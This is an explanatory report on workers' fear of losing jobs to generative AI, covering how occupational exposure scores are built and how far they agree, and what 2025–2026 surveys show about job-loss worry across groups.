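# Fear of job loss and professional identity among workers exposed to generative AI

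## What job insecurity, professional identity and exposure to AI mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made it familiar to the public; other examples are Claude, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney. These systems produce the kinds of work that writers, illustrators, programmers and office staff are paid to do, and many people in those occupations worry about what that means for them. Economists who study this worry mostly ask how likely people think they are to lose their jobs, and whether employment records support those expectations. Psychologists ask more about what the work means to people and whether they still recognise themselves in it. Both groups describe workers as "exposed" or "threatened", but they do not always mean the same thing by those words.

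A copywriter has written product pages and newsletters for a furniture retailer for some years. The retailer's marketing manager now drafts the pages with a chatbot and sends them over for polishing. Exposure is about whether AI could do the copywriter's tasks, displacement is about whether the paid work will go, and what the copywriter believes about either is a third question. The answers can differ. The chatbot may write a decent first draft while the retailer keeps the copywriter on, because somebody has to check what the page promises about the sofa. Or the retailer may drop the copywriter even though the drafts have got worse, because they cost almost nothing. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) makes the same distinction in its summary: AI may take over many tasks within jobs, perhaps without eliminating the jobs.

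In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) measured exposure, displacement and belief separately. They took exposure from a published score for each occupation, and they looked for displacement in job postings and the US government's labour force survey. To measure belief, they asked American workers to estimate, from 0 to 100%, their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Economists call this estimate a subjective job-loss probability. The question specifies a cause and a period, which makes answers comparable, but it suits employees better than freelancers, who can lose a client without exactly losing a job.

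### Losing the job and losing the work

Job insecurity is a worker's own sense that the job, or something valuable in it, is at risk. It is quantitative when the worker expects to lose the job, and qualitative when the worker expects to keep the job but lose features that made it worth having, such as interesting tasks, a say in how to do them, or prospects of promotion. The Fortune article *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe* (Zillman, 2026) describes job insecurity as "in the eye of the beholder", so an economist cannot measure it from an occupation's AI exposure score or a firm's payroll. Zillman also reports that worrying about losing a job can harm well-being about as much as losing one.

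Zillman also describes a wider fear of becoming obsolete. A data scientist may worry about being laid off, or that data science will cease to exist as a profession. The copywriter can bear losing the furniture account if other retailers still hire copywriters, but much less easily if nobody pays for copy any more. A survey question about "your job" in "the next two years" measures only part of this fear, because someone can report a low risk of losing their job and still expect the occupation to be gone in ten years.

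Professional identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to an occupation and being good at its work. If the retailer keeps the copywriter at the same pay but changes the job to correcting chatbot drafts, employment records will show no change. Quantitative insecurity may even fall if the retailer offers a longer contract. But the copywriter now rarely uses the skill that distinguished them from the marketing manager, an ear for the brand's voice. If they took pride in that skill, they have lost something that the salary does not replace. Psychologists who study such cases use the term identity threat for expected harm to the value, meaning or continuation of an identity.

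Qualitative insecurity and identity threat overlap but are not the same. A writer can lose flexible hours, a valued feature of many jobs, without feeling any less of a writer. A novelist who loses the copywriting that paid the rent may likewise keep their sense of vocation despite serious financial trouble.

Workers describe both kinds of loss in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which draws on free-text answers from users of the company's chatbot, Claude. One software developer still had a job but found it harder because "when AI arrived, the project managers started giving harder and harder tickets". A market researcher was sure that AI made them more capable but thought it might later replace their work. Some writers and fine artists found AI too rigid to help with their own work, but still feared that its spread would make work harder to find.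 Workers can fear AI without thinking it is good, because their next commission depends on what the buyer will accept. These respondents all had personal Claude accounts and chose to answer, so their remarks show that such experiences occur but are weak evidence of how common they are.

### How economists build an exposure score

To compare fear with what AI can do, a researcher needs a number for each occupation. The one that most studies use goes back to Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, the non-profit OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They began with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The version they used has 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Their raters put each task into one of three classes:

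- E1, direct exposure: a worker with access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could finish the task in half the time or less, at equal quality.
- E2, exposure with added software: the language model alone would not save that much time, but software that developers could build on top of it would.
- E0, no exposure: AI would save little or no time, or the quality would drop.

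Work done with AI is of "equal quality" here if a third party, usually the person who receives it, would not notice or care that AI had helped. A copywriter may find the chatbot's version of a product page flat, but if the retailer cannot tell the difference or does not mind it, the task counts as exposed. The rubric therefore uses the buyer's standard of good work, which is often not the one professionals base their self-respect on.

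From the three classes Eloundou and colleagues calculated three scores for each occupation. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks in those classes, then

- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha gives the lowest estimate of exposure and zeta the highest. Beta, which other researchers usually use, gives half weight to tasks that would need extra software, because someone must first invest in building it.

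Suppose the copywriter has ten tasks of equal weight. Four are E1, such as drafting product descriptions and shortening them for a newsletter. Three are E2, such as checking the copy against the retailer's stock database, which a chatbot cannot reach by itself. The last three are E0, such as visiting the workshop to see how the chairs are made. Alpha is then 0.40, beta is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55, and zeta is 0.70. The real calculation gives tasks that O\*NET marks as core to an occupation twice the weight of supplementary ones. The table compares this invented case with the results from Eloundou and colleagues' human raters.

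| Score | Invented copywriter | Mean of all occupations | Occupations with half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.40 | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| Beta | 0.55 | 0.30 | 21.6% |
| Zeta | 0.70 | 0.46 | 47.3% |

The last column uses the same set of ratings in every row. Only the weight given to E2 changes, and it moves the share of heavily exposed occupations from about one in fifty to nearly one in two. The copywriter also scores below the halfway mark on alpha and above it on beta. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, then recalculated the results for every E2 weight from zero to one. With the usual weight of one half, the version of their index adjusted to records of actual AI use counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores; with a weight of zero, it counted more. They conclude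 that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much unrealised potential one wants to count as exposure today.

The half weight that beta gives to tasks needing added software matters even more for visual artists. Eloundou and colleagues counted image generation as added software, so a drawing that Midjourney can produce in seconds adds nothing to an illustrator's alpha and only half a task to beta. Writing copy that ChatGPT can produce counts as a full task in both measures. When a ranking by beta puts writers above illustrators, this rule may explain part of the gap.

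The score has other limits, several of which Eloundou and colleagues state. It does not distinguish automation, where AI does a task in the worker's place, from augmentation, where AI helps the worker do it. It assumes that an occupation can be broken down into a list of tasks, although competent work may depend on tacit skills that no list contains. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they mostly judged general work activities without seeing which occupation each belonged to. Estimates of the share of *workers* exposed rely on official employment figures that mainly cover people who are not self-employed, which leaves out many freelance writers and illustrators.

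Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the tasks. Its labels for direct exposure matched the human labels on 80.8% of tasks, which is only a little higher than chance. GPT-4 and the human raters each labeled only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who picked 15% at random would agree on roughly three-quarters of all tasks. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.22 for direct exposure and 0.59 for beta.

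The ratings also go out of date. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that they capture what a language model could do in early 2023, against a list of American job tasks, and argues that these limitations compound one another. Mouchel and colleagues told their AI raters to imagine a 2026 system that plans, browses the web and works in ordinary office software through the worker's own access. Under that description, some old E2 tasks become E1. If two of the copywriter's three E2 tasks moved to E1, beta would rise from 0.55 to 0.65 without any change in the job.

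We could infer little about a worker's professional identity from even a perfect score of this kind. Two copywriters could both score 0.55, but one can hand the chatbot the invoices, formatting and keyword lists, while the other sees it take over the headlines and first drafts. The first may be glad of the help. O\*NET's distinction between core and supplementary tasks does not capture this difference, because it describes the occupation, not what a particular person cares about in it.

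### Scores from records of actual use

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed a score called observed exposure. It is meant to show which of the tasks that AI could speed up are already being automated with it at work. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies as fully exposed, but Anthropic's researchers had not seen anyone use Claude for this task. Legal constraints, the need for special software or a required human check can all prevent people from using AI even where it is feasible.

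In the formula described by Mouchel and colleagues, a task gets a positive score only if it appears at least 100 times in Anthropic's sample of work-related traffic and has a rating of 0.5 or more (E1 or E2) from Eloundou and colleagues. Its score then depends on how people use Claude for it. Fully automated use counts as 1, use that assists a person counts as 0.5, and a mixture falls in between. The occupation's score is the average of all its task scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes up.

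The copywriter's seven E1 and E2 tasks all pass the feasibility test. Suppose four of them appear often enough in the records, two as automated work and two as assistance, and all ten tasks take equal time. Observed exposure is then (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.30, compared with a beta of 0.55.

Similar and larger gaps occur in real occupations. Anthropic gives computer and mathematical occupations a beta of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any single occupation, at 75%. Thirty percent of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero because their tasks hardly appear in the traffic. These figures date from early 2026, and Anthropic expects them to rise as AI improves and more people adopt it.

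Records of use are better evidence than opinions about feasibility in one respect, since they show that somebody did the task with AI. But the score still depends on the older ratings. Mouchel and colleagues note that a task rated E0 in 2023 gets no observed exposure, however often people now use Claude for it. A zero may also mean that nobody does the task with AI, or that people do it with ChatGPT or a specialised product, such as those that lawyers use.

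The users of any one product also differ from the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but generate 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its business traffic. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. To see how much this matters, Yin and Ogut rebuilt a composite score of the same type using conversation shares from a different source each time, and put each version into the same statistical model of employment. When they replaced Claude's consumer data with its business data, the estimated effect of exposure changed sign. They conclude that scores from usage records are better at showing where AI assists its present users than where it replaces people. Usage records leave out, for example, a copywriter who has lost work and left the trade.

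### How far the scores agree

Because O\*NET contains so many tasks, researchers now often have an AI model rate them, as Eloundou and colleagues did with GPT-4. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested whether different models give the same ratings. They gave GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 the same task descriptions and the 2023 rubric. The highest mean exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models on the labels fell as low as 57%.

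*Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, published by Yin's own university, Northwestern, reports that between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks could be affected, depending on the model. The share of *occupations* at high risk varies more widely, from 3% to 51%. People easily confuse the two ranges. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin for IZA World of Labor, applies the 14% and 51% figures to the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". Applying them to tasks fits the working paper, whose 3.6-fold gap concerns mean exposure.

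An occupation's exposure rating can vary widely depending on which AI model does the rating. Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rates them as much less so. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, economists were 10% exposed in the original GPT-4 scores, just over 50% in GPT-5's and 80% in Claude's.

Newer models may give higher scores because their training data covers newer AI, which would make those scores more accurate. This probably accounts for some of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it does not explain Gemini 2.5, which is also newer than GPT-4 and gave the lowest ratings. The Financial Times points to differences in how the models interpret the question. Unlike Gemini's ratings, Claude's count supervising human workers as something AI tools can do, which raises the scores of both chief executives and factory supervisors.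 The newspaper adds that the ratings from GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, are closest to measured use of AI. The newer models may exaggerate, or their ratings may reflect uses that people have not yet adopted.

The choice of model also affects estimates of how AI changes employment. Yin and colleagues used each model's scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how employment changed in more and less exposed groups before and after an event, here the arrival of generative AI. With one model's ratings, US counties with more exposed work had significantly lower employment than the comparison would predict. With another model's ratings and the same employment data, the estimate was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the analysis of individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on the model.

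Yin and colleagues regard the method as circular because it uses AI to measure exposure to AI. However, their results do not rule out consistent ratings by AI models. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had three newer models rate how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each task by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward for success. Their rubric first screens out physical tasks and then requires eight separate scores, including whether anyone can verify the result and how quickly feedback arrives. At the level of occupations, the other two models' ratings correlated at about 0.97 with the main model's. The more detailed rubric may well explain this consistency, but the models were also newer, so the comparison does not isolate the rubric's effect.

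Such agreement is some reassurance that the measure is reliable, but it doesn't establish what is being measured. Musicians score high on the 2023 measure and low on this one, partly because there is no simple test a system could use to check whether a piece of music is good. Proofreaders rank second highest of 894 occupations. Copywriters do some work of both kinds. The research organisation Equitable Growth objects more fundamentally that nobody can yet compare exposure estimates with evidence of what they are supposed to predict, so nobody knows whether they are correct.

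Comparisons between fear and "measured" exposure call for caution because measured exposure is itself an estimate with a wide margin of error. An accountant who puts the chance of losing the job at 40% may seem alarmist compared with Gemini's rating but quite level-headed compared with Claude's. Neither rating can show that the accountant is wrong, since a share of tasks is not a probability of dismissal.

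## How many workers fear losing their jobs to AI

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of people who expect or fear losing work to AI ranges from 6% to more than half, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. Two surveys asked people directly how worried they were about their own job, and their results were fairly similar. About four in ten workers were at least somewhat worried, and about one in seven was very worried.

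In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 38% of UK workers were worried about "your own job being replaced by AI" (16% very worried and 22% somewhat worried). The polling firm Opinium surveyed 1,215 workers for the report in April 2026. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 about losing a job or having hours cut because of AI. It found that 29% were worried, but another 30% said they were not working. Excluding that group, the share who were worried is 29 out of 70, or about 41%, including about 14% who were very worried. The American question fits freelancers better because it also covers reduced hours.

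Far fewer workers predict outright that AI will take their job. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), commissioned by an American advocacy group, asked 1,309 employed people in June 2026 which of five statements came closest to their view of AI and their own job. Six percent picked "AI will replace my job". Thirty-four percent expected it to help them with some tasks, and another 34% expected no effect. A further 24%, four times the share who expected to be replaced, picked one of two statements closer to qualitative insecurity: 12% expected to keep their job but find some tasks harder, and 12% expected to keep it but find it less fulfilling or satisfying.

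SHRM, the American association for human resources managers, also asked workers for a probability, as Hartley and colleagues did. Respondents moved a slider from 0 to 100% to show how likely their employer was to eliminate their current job within five years "because generative AI has made the role obsolete". Thirty-nine percent chose zero, and a clear majority chose 10% or less. These results cover only the 9,146 respondents who worked in the 46 occupations with at least 100 respondents each, though news reports tend to cite the survey's full sample of 20,262 US workers. SHRM warns that the 46 occupations do not represent the country.

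Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of American adults worried about AI putting them or someone they live with out of work. *As organizations race to adopt AI in 2026* (2026), a release from the consulting firm Mercer, puts the figure at 40% among employees in many countries. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov ask nearly 52,000 Americans about 20 possible harms from AI, and 64% were worried about job loss. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers the number of jobs in the country. Hayes and Northup's *Job insecurity* (2026) reports on a worldwide survey in which ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, asked workers whether their job was safe.

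| Survey | Who and when | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 1,309 employed Americans, June 2026 | Which of five statements is closest to your view of AI and your own job | 6%: "AI will replace my job" |
| SHRM | 9,146 US workers in 46 occupations, 2025 | Chance that your employer will eliminate your job within five years because of generative AI | 39% said zero; most said 10% or less |
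| Hayes and Northup (ADP) | Over 39,000 workers in 36 markets, late summer 2025 | Whether you agree that your job is safe from elimination, for any reason | 22% strongly agreed |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adults, February–March 2026 | How worried you are that you "could lose your job or see your hours reduced" due to AI | 29% worried (about 41% of those working) |
| King's College London | 1,215 UK workers, April 2026 | How worried you are about "your own job being replaced by AI" | 38% worried |
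| Mercer | Employees among nearly 12,000 respondents worldwide, 2026 report | Described as "concern about job loss due to AI" | 40% |
| Reuters (with Ipsos) | 4,531 US adults, June 2026 | Described as worry that AI could put you or someone in your household out of work | 53% |
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Which of 20 harms concern you, and how much on a five-point scale | 64% gave job loss two points or more |
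| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Whether AI will lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 71%: fewer |

### Why the answers differ so much

Workers can worry about losing a job they expect to keep, and this alone can reconcile the SHRM result with the British one. A copywriter who sees a 10% chance of losing the job within five years, or about 2% a year, would probably expect to keep it but could still worry about paying a mortgage. The same person could therefore be counted in both SHRM's unconcerned majority and King's College London's worried 38%. The Ipsos question was stricter still, because its list had no statement for people who thought that AI *might* replace them.

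The share of workers counted as worried also depends on the threshold pollsters choose. In the British survey, counting only the very worried would cut the figure from 38% to 16%. Anthropic used a low threshold, counting everyone who gave at least two points out of five, a level it labelled "somewhat worried". Its respondents were rating job loss as one of AI's possible harms, so even someone with a secure job, or no job, could give it five.

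Asking about the household raises the figure because most people live with someone whose job they can also worry about. Suppose a respondent and their partner both work, and the respondent has a 41% chance of worrying about each job, the Annenberg figure for Americans who work. If the two worries were independent, the chance of having at least one would be 1 − 0.59², or about 65%. If they always occurred together, it would stay at 41%. Reuters's 53% falls between these values. Real households vary more than this, and some contain no workers, but the household wording could account for the whole difference between the two American surveys.

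The effect of the time horizon is harder to isolate because surveys that differ in horizon usually differ in other ways too. In one fairly clean comparison from King's College London, 32% of the British public thought AI was mainly replacing workers now, and 47% thought it would mainly be doing so in five years. When a question gives no date, like the one about "your own job being replaced by AI", respondents have to choose their own time horizon.

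### A question that did not mention AI

The ADP survey has probably had the most misleading coverage. Only 22% of workers strongly agreed that their job was safe from elimination, and Lichtenberg (2026) explained this result in the Fortune article *Workers around the world are scared* by writing, "The culprit is hiding in plain sight: artificial intelligence." But ADP's question did not mention AI, and a worker who feared a recession, a merger or a bad manager had just as much reason to disagree. The other 78% also include people who agreed, but not strongly, so they can't all be counted as afraid.

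The details don't fit well with AI being the main cause. Hayes and Northup describe the 22% as little changed from 2024, although generative AI spread through many workplaces that year. They found that 30% of knowledge workers felt safe, compared with 18% of skilled task workers and 16% of people doing repetitive tasks. The least secure sectors included transport, warehousing, agriculture and hospitality. Generative AI exposure scores are mostly lower for the groups that felt less secure.

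The differences between countries, from 5% in Japan to 38% in Nigeria, probably reflect local labour markets and how readily people choose the strongest answer on a scale as much as they reflect technology. Zillman, who reported on the same survey, quotes a Mercer consultant on another likely source of unease, which is that workers feel stuck because employers are neither hiring nor firing much. ADP's figure is a useful measure of job insecurity in general, but it doesn't show how much of that insecurity comes from AI.

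### One's own job and other people's

People worry much more about AI's effect on employment overall than about its effect on their own job. The British survey gives the best measure of this gap because the same workers answered both questions on the same scale. Thirty-eight percent were worried about their own job, and 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. Among Americans, 6% told Ipsos that AI would replace them, while 67% of the labour force thought that AI would make work worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure. The 67% figure comes from a choice between an optimistic statement and a pessimistic one, so the size of the American gap means little.

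Workers can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without expecting to lose their own. If everybody expected one job in ten to disappear, and knew which ones, a tenth of workers would fear for their own jobs and the rest could still reasonably fear a recession. The British public expects the losses to be concentrated in certain occupations. Forty-six percent think that AI will replace computer programmers or reduce their number, and 44% think so of graphic designers, but only 8% think so of builders. Pew asked about the number of jobs in 20 years, which could fall without anyone being laid off if employers stop replacing people who retire.

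Workers are probably still somewhat too optimistic about their own risk. In the same study, 60% of people thought that AI had harmed other people's ability to think, while 27% thought that it had harmed their own. We would expect this pattern if people exempt themselves from a general danger, although the finding concerns thinking, not employment. The 39% of SHRM's respondents who put their risk at exactly zero also suggest some optimism, because it is hard to be certain about any employer's plans over five years. A better test would ask workers to rate their own risk and that of a colleague in the same job. If most people rated the colleague's risk higher, differences between jobs could not explain the result.

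Workers may think AI threatens other people's jobs more than their own because they know their own jobs better. They know which of their tasks a chatbot handles badly and how much their manager depends on them, but they don't know this about strangers. SHRM's results support this explanation to some extent, since beliefs varied with the content of the work. In five occupations, four of them in computing and mathematics, the median worker put the risk at 20% or more. Employers, who should know their own plans, also worry less about their own organisations. King's College London found that 45% of employers worried about AI replacing jobs in their own organisation, while 63% worried about the economic impact of job losses. Only 26% of employers expected AI to replace more than a quarter of their own entry-level roles within three years, while 45% of workers expected losses on that scale among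 entry-level roles generally. Employers may be better informed, or they may share workers' tendency to expect job losses elsewhere.

News coverage could produce the gap between fear for the economy and fear for one's own job, without any bias in how people see themselves. Layoff reports and forecasts give totals for companies or countries, not the risk to an individual's job, and everyone sees much the same ones. If coverage has this effect, fear for the economy should be similar across groups, while fear for oneself should vary with the job. The surveys mostly support this. Worry about the economic impact hardly differed between British workers, students and young people. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) reports that the gloomy view of AI at work was consistent across race, gender, education and income, while views of one's own job differed by education.

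Workers' worry about their own jobs also differs by party, which complicates this division between shared news and private knowledge. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, about 48% of working Democrats worried about their own job or hours, compared with about 31% of working Republicans (excluding those who said they were not working). Different occupations may explain some of that difference but are unlikely to explain all of it, so a person's general view of AI probably affects even how they judge their own prospects. Concentrated losses, better information about one's own job and shared headlines can together account for much of the gap between fear for workers in general and fear for oneself, but the surveys do not show how much optimism adds.

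### What has changed since 2024

The 53% from June 2026 can't be compared with an earlier Reuters/Ipsos result to show a trend, because the June 2026 question was about the respondent's household and the earlier one was about the country. In the earlier poll, which BusinessWorld reported in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently".

Pew's surveys provide the clearest trend over time. In August 2024, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and by June 2026, 71% did. The share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. People had grown more pessimistic about employment in general, but this does not necessarily mean that more of them feared losing their own jobs.

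Mercer reports a steeper rise in a measure closer to personal fear, from 28% of employees in 2024 to 40% in 2026, but it is less clear what question those employees were answering. Mercer's *Why a compelling employee value proposition is the new talent advantage* (2026) uses the same two figures for "technology-driven job losses", a wider category. Washinmura's *Workers' Confidence Hits Record Low Amid AI Job Displacement Fears* (2026) describes the 40% as workers who called replacement by AI one of their biggest concerns, but it is a machine-processed news item and so a weak source. If respondents picked their main concerns from a list, the figure would depend on what else was on the list, and could rise because another worry had faded.

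Other recurring surveys show less change. ADP's measure of job security barely moved between 2024 and 2025, though for the reasons given above, AI would affect that measure only slightly. SHRM's *The Global Employee Monitor*, which covers more than 10,700 workers in 26 countries, describes AI use as growing while "worker concerns remain muted". Americans do seem to have become gloomier about AI and jobs since 2024, but the evidence that workers have become more afraid for their own jobs comes largely from Mercer.

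### Which groups worry most

Pessimism about the job market has risen fastest among young adults. Pew Research Center found that the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, matching the share among people aged 30 to 64. Only those aged 65 and over were less pessimistic, at 63%. But in the Annenberg survey, about 33% of workers under 30 were worried about their own jobs, compared with about 48% of those aged 30 to 49. These subgroups are small, so the figures are rough.

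One reason may be that a question about losing a job doesn't suit young people still looking for their first one, who may instead fear that nobody will hire them. Sixty percent of the university students in the British study agreed that AI would make the job market much tougher by the time they graduated. ADP's results on general job security are mixed. Workers aged 18 to 26 felt least secure in Australia (ADP, 2026), while a separate report found that younger workers felt most secure in Singapore (ADP, 2026). Reuters found that household worry was fairly even across ages.

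Surveys that ask about AI by name mostly find more worry among graduates than among other workers. In Britain, 45% of graduate workers feared for their own job, against 34% of other workers. Anthropic found that people in the United States with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than those with no more than a high school education. Reuters, however, reports little difference by education, perhaps because graduates and non-graduates often live in the same household.

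Graduates are also more hopeful about AI. Forty-one percent of British graduate workers were excited about AI making their own job easier or more interesting, compared with 28% of non-graduates. In the American survey by Ipsos, nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would improve their job, compared with only one in five of those with a high school education or less. AI affects graduates' work more, for better and for worse, so both hope and fear are more common among them. This also helps explain why ADP's knowledge workers could feel relatively safe, since they may be more exposed to AI than warehouse workers but still have a lower overall risk of losing their jobs.

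There is less evidence on how fear varies with pay. A poll by HarrisX for the training charity Merit America found that 49% of workers earning under $50,000 a year thought they could lose their job to AI, and 56% thought they might have to change jobs because of it. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) presents these results as a sign of fear among low-paid workers. The figures cover only workers below that income, so they don't establish whether better-paid workers fear AI less. The 49% could also include workers who think losing their job to AI is possible but unlikely.

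Senior staff appear to feel the most secure in their jobs, but they are also among the most worried about technology. In the ADP survey, 35% of top executives strongly agreed that their job was safe, against 18% of employees who managed nobody. Hayes and Northup attribute this to executives' better view of the organisation and greater say over staffing. Mercer surveyed more than 8,500 full-time workers in ten countries in March 2025 and found that managers (59%) and executives (62%) were among the most worried about technology reshaping their roles. Executives may therefore expect to keep their jobs while worrying that the work will change a great deal.

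## Whether exposed workers and heavy users of AI fear more

In most surveys that measured both fear and exposure, workers in occupations whose tasks AI can do are somewhat more afraid of losing their jobs to it than other workers are. Results conflict for people who use AI, who fear for their jobs more than non-users do in some surveys, while in others the most worried workers are those who never use it.

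### Fear in more exposed occupations

Hartley and colleagues divided their American respondents at the median of beta, the exposure score that gives half weight to tasks needing added software. Workers in the more exposed group put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 21% on average, compared with 16% in the less exposed group.

The polling firm Gallup asks a panel of US employees how likely it is that new technology, automation, robots or AI will eliminate their job within five years. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis matched the answers from four waves between 2023 and early 2026 with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Here too, workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear losing their jobs, and the gap began to widen in the first quarter of 2026.

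*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Forty percent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. The mix of countries may account for part of that difference, because Indian respondents were more concerned about automation and the Indian sample was 84% white-collar, compared with 65% to 71% in the other countries.

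In its study of 80,508 Claude users, Anthropic compared fear with observed exposure, a score it bases on what people use Claude for. For every ten-point rise in exposure, the share of people who thought AI was already replacing them at work, or soon would, rose by 1.3 percentage points. At that rate, the share would be about ten percentage points higher in an occupation with 75% exposure, like computer programming, than in one with zero exposure. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

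These users answered open questions about their hopes and fears for AI, and were not asked directly whether they feared for their jobs. Anthropic then had Claude classify the answers, infer each person's occupation and mark anyone who described a threat to their own role. A teacher who worries about work but writes only about pupils would count as unworried. The result is also partly circular, because Claude often inferred occupations from what people had last used a chatbot for. Someone who mentions debugging is likely to be classed as a software developer, and software developers score high on exposure because people often use Claude for code.

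Anthropic sells Claude and supplied the exposure score, the respondents and the classifier. It acknowledges that respondents chose to take part and that Claude's inferences could be wrong. It recommends checking the results with direct questions. Gallup and Hartley et al. asked such questions and found a correlation in the same direction, so Anthropic's method is unlikely to have produced the whole correlation.

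Results by industry from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston fit less well. *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) reports on a panel of about 1,300 American household heads surveyed in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Workers counted as worried if they rated their agreement with "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 2025, worry was most common in consumer services (23%) and leisure services (21%), compared with 15% in firm services and 2% in educational services.

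Much of the work in leisure services is physical and scores low for exposure, while much of teaching consists of preparing and explaining texts. Each industry had few respondents, so chance may explain some of this. Workers may also be judging how easily their employer could dismiss them, which exposure scores don't measure.

An occupation's exposure score is also the same for a trainee as for someone with thirty years' experience. Anthropic found that early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to express concern about displacement, although Claude could infer career stage for only about half the sample. Sixty percent of early-career workers said they benefited from AI, compared with 80% of senior professionals. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a second study, the Economic Index Survey (Anthropic, 2026), which asked direct questions and linked the answers of about 9,700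 users to records of their Claude use. Early-career workers again worried most about losing their jobs, and they estimated that AI could do a larger share of their work than more experienced workers did.

Early-career workers' fear may therefore track how exposed their own tasks are, which an average for the whole occupation hides. The Annenberg survey found less worry among workers under 30 than among those aged 30 to 49, but it covered every kind of job. By contrast, computer and mathematical occupations make up roughly 30% of the Economic Index Survey's sample.

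### How large a risk workers see

Workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. SHRM found that most workers saw a risk of 10% or less over five years. These results can both be true, because a few high answers can raise the average even when most answers are low. In Hartley and colleagues' data, 53% of people who did not use AI at work put their risk below 5%, as did 40% of those who used it. One in ten users put it above 50%, and those answers alone contribute at least five points to the users' average of 25%.

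These figures come from fewer people than the survey's total of 25,146 respondents. Hartley and colleagues ran six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026 and did not ask about job loss in the first. In the next four they asked only people who used generative AI at work, and in March 2026 they asked everyone who had heard of the technology. The non-users' average of 18% therefore comes from a single wave, while the users' 25% may include answers from 2025. If it does, and fear rose between then and March 2026, the gap in March 2026 was wider than seven points.

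To show that 20% is high, Hartley and colleagues compare it with the risk of losing a job for any reason, but their benchmarks are inconsistent. In the introduction, they put workers' estimate of that risk at 16% to 18% a year. In a later section, they put it at 13%, citing a New York Fed survey, and add that 16% of workers actually lost a job within a year, according to the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), a government household survey. In the conclusion, they write that the 20% slightly exceeds the SIPP's job-loss rate over *two* years.

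The comparison in the conclusion is hard to reconcile with a one-year rate of 16%. If the risk were the same each year, the two-year rate would be 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. It would be lower if the same people kept losing jobs, but it would fall below 20% only if at least three-quarters of the second year's losses hit people who had already lost a job in the first.

The survey's 20% risk over two years is about 10.6% a year, because 0.894² is 0.8. AI would then make up about four-fifths of the total risk that workers perceive if that total is 13%, and about three-fifths if it is 18%. Both shares seem too high, because 42% of workers in a spring 2026 survey called the economy the biggest threat to their job security, while 17% named AI (SurveyMonkey, 2026). People may give a higher number when a question mentions only one cause, since they do not have to divide the risk among several. The 20%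 is therefore more useful for comparing groups who answered the same question than for measuring AI's share of the total risk they perceive.

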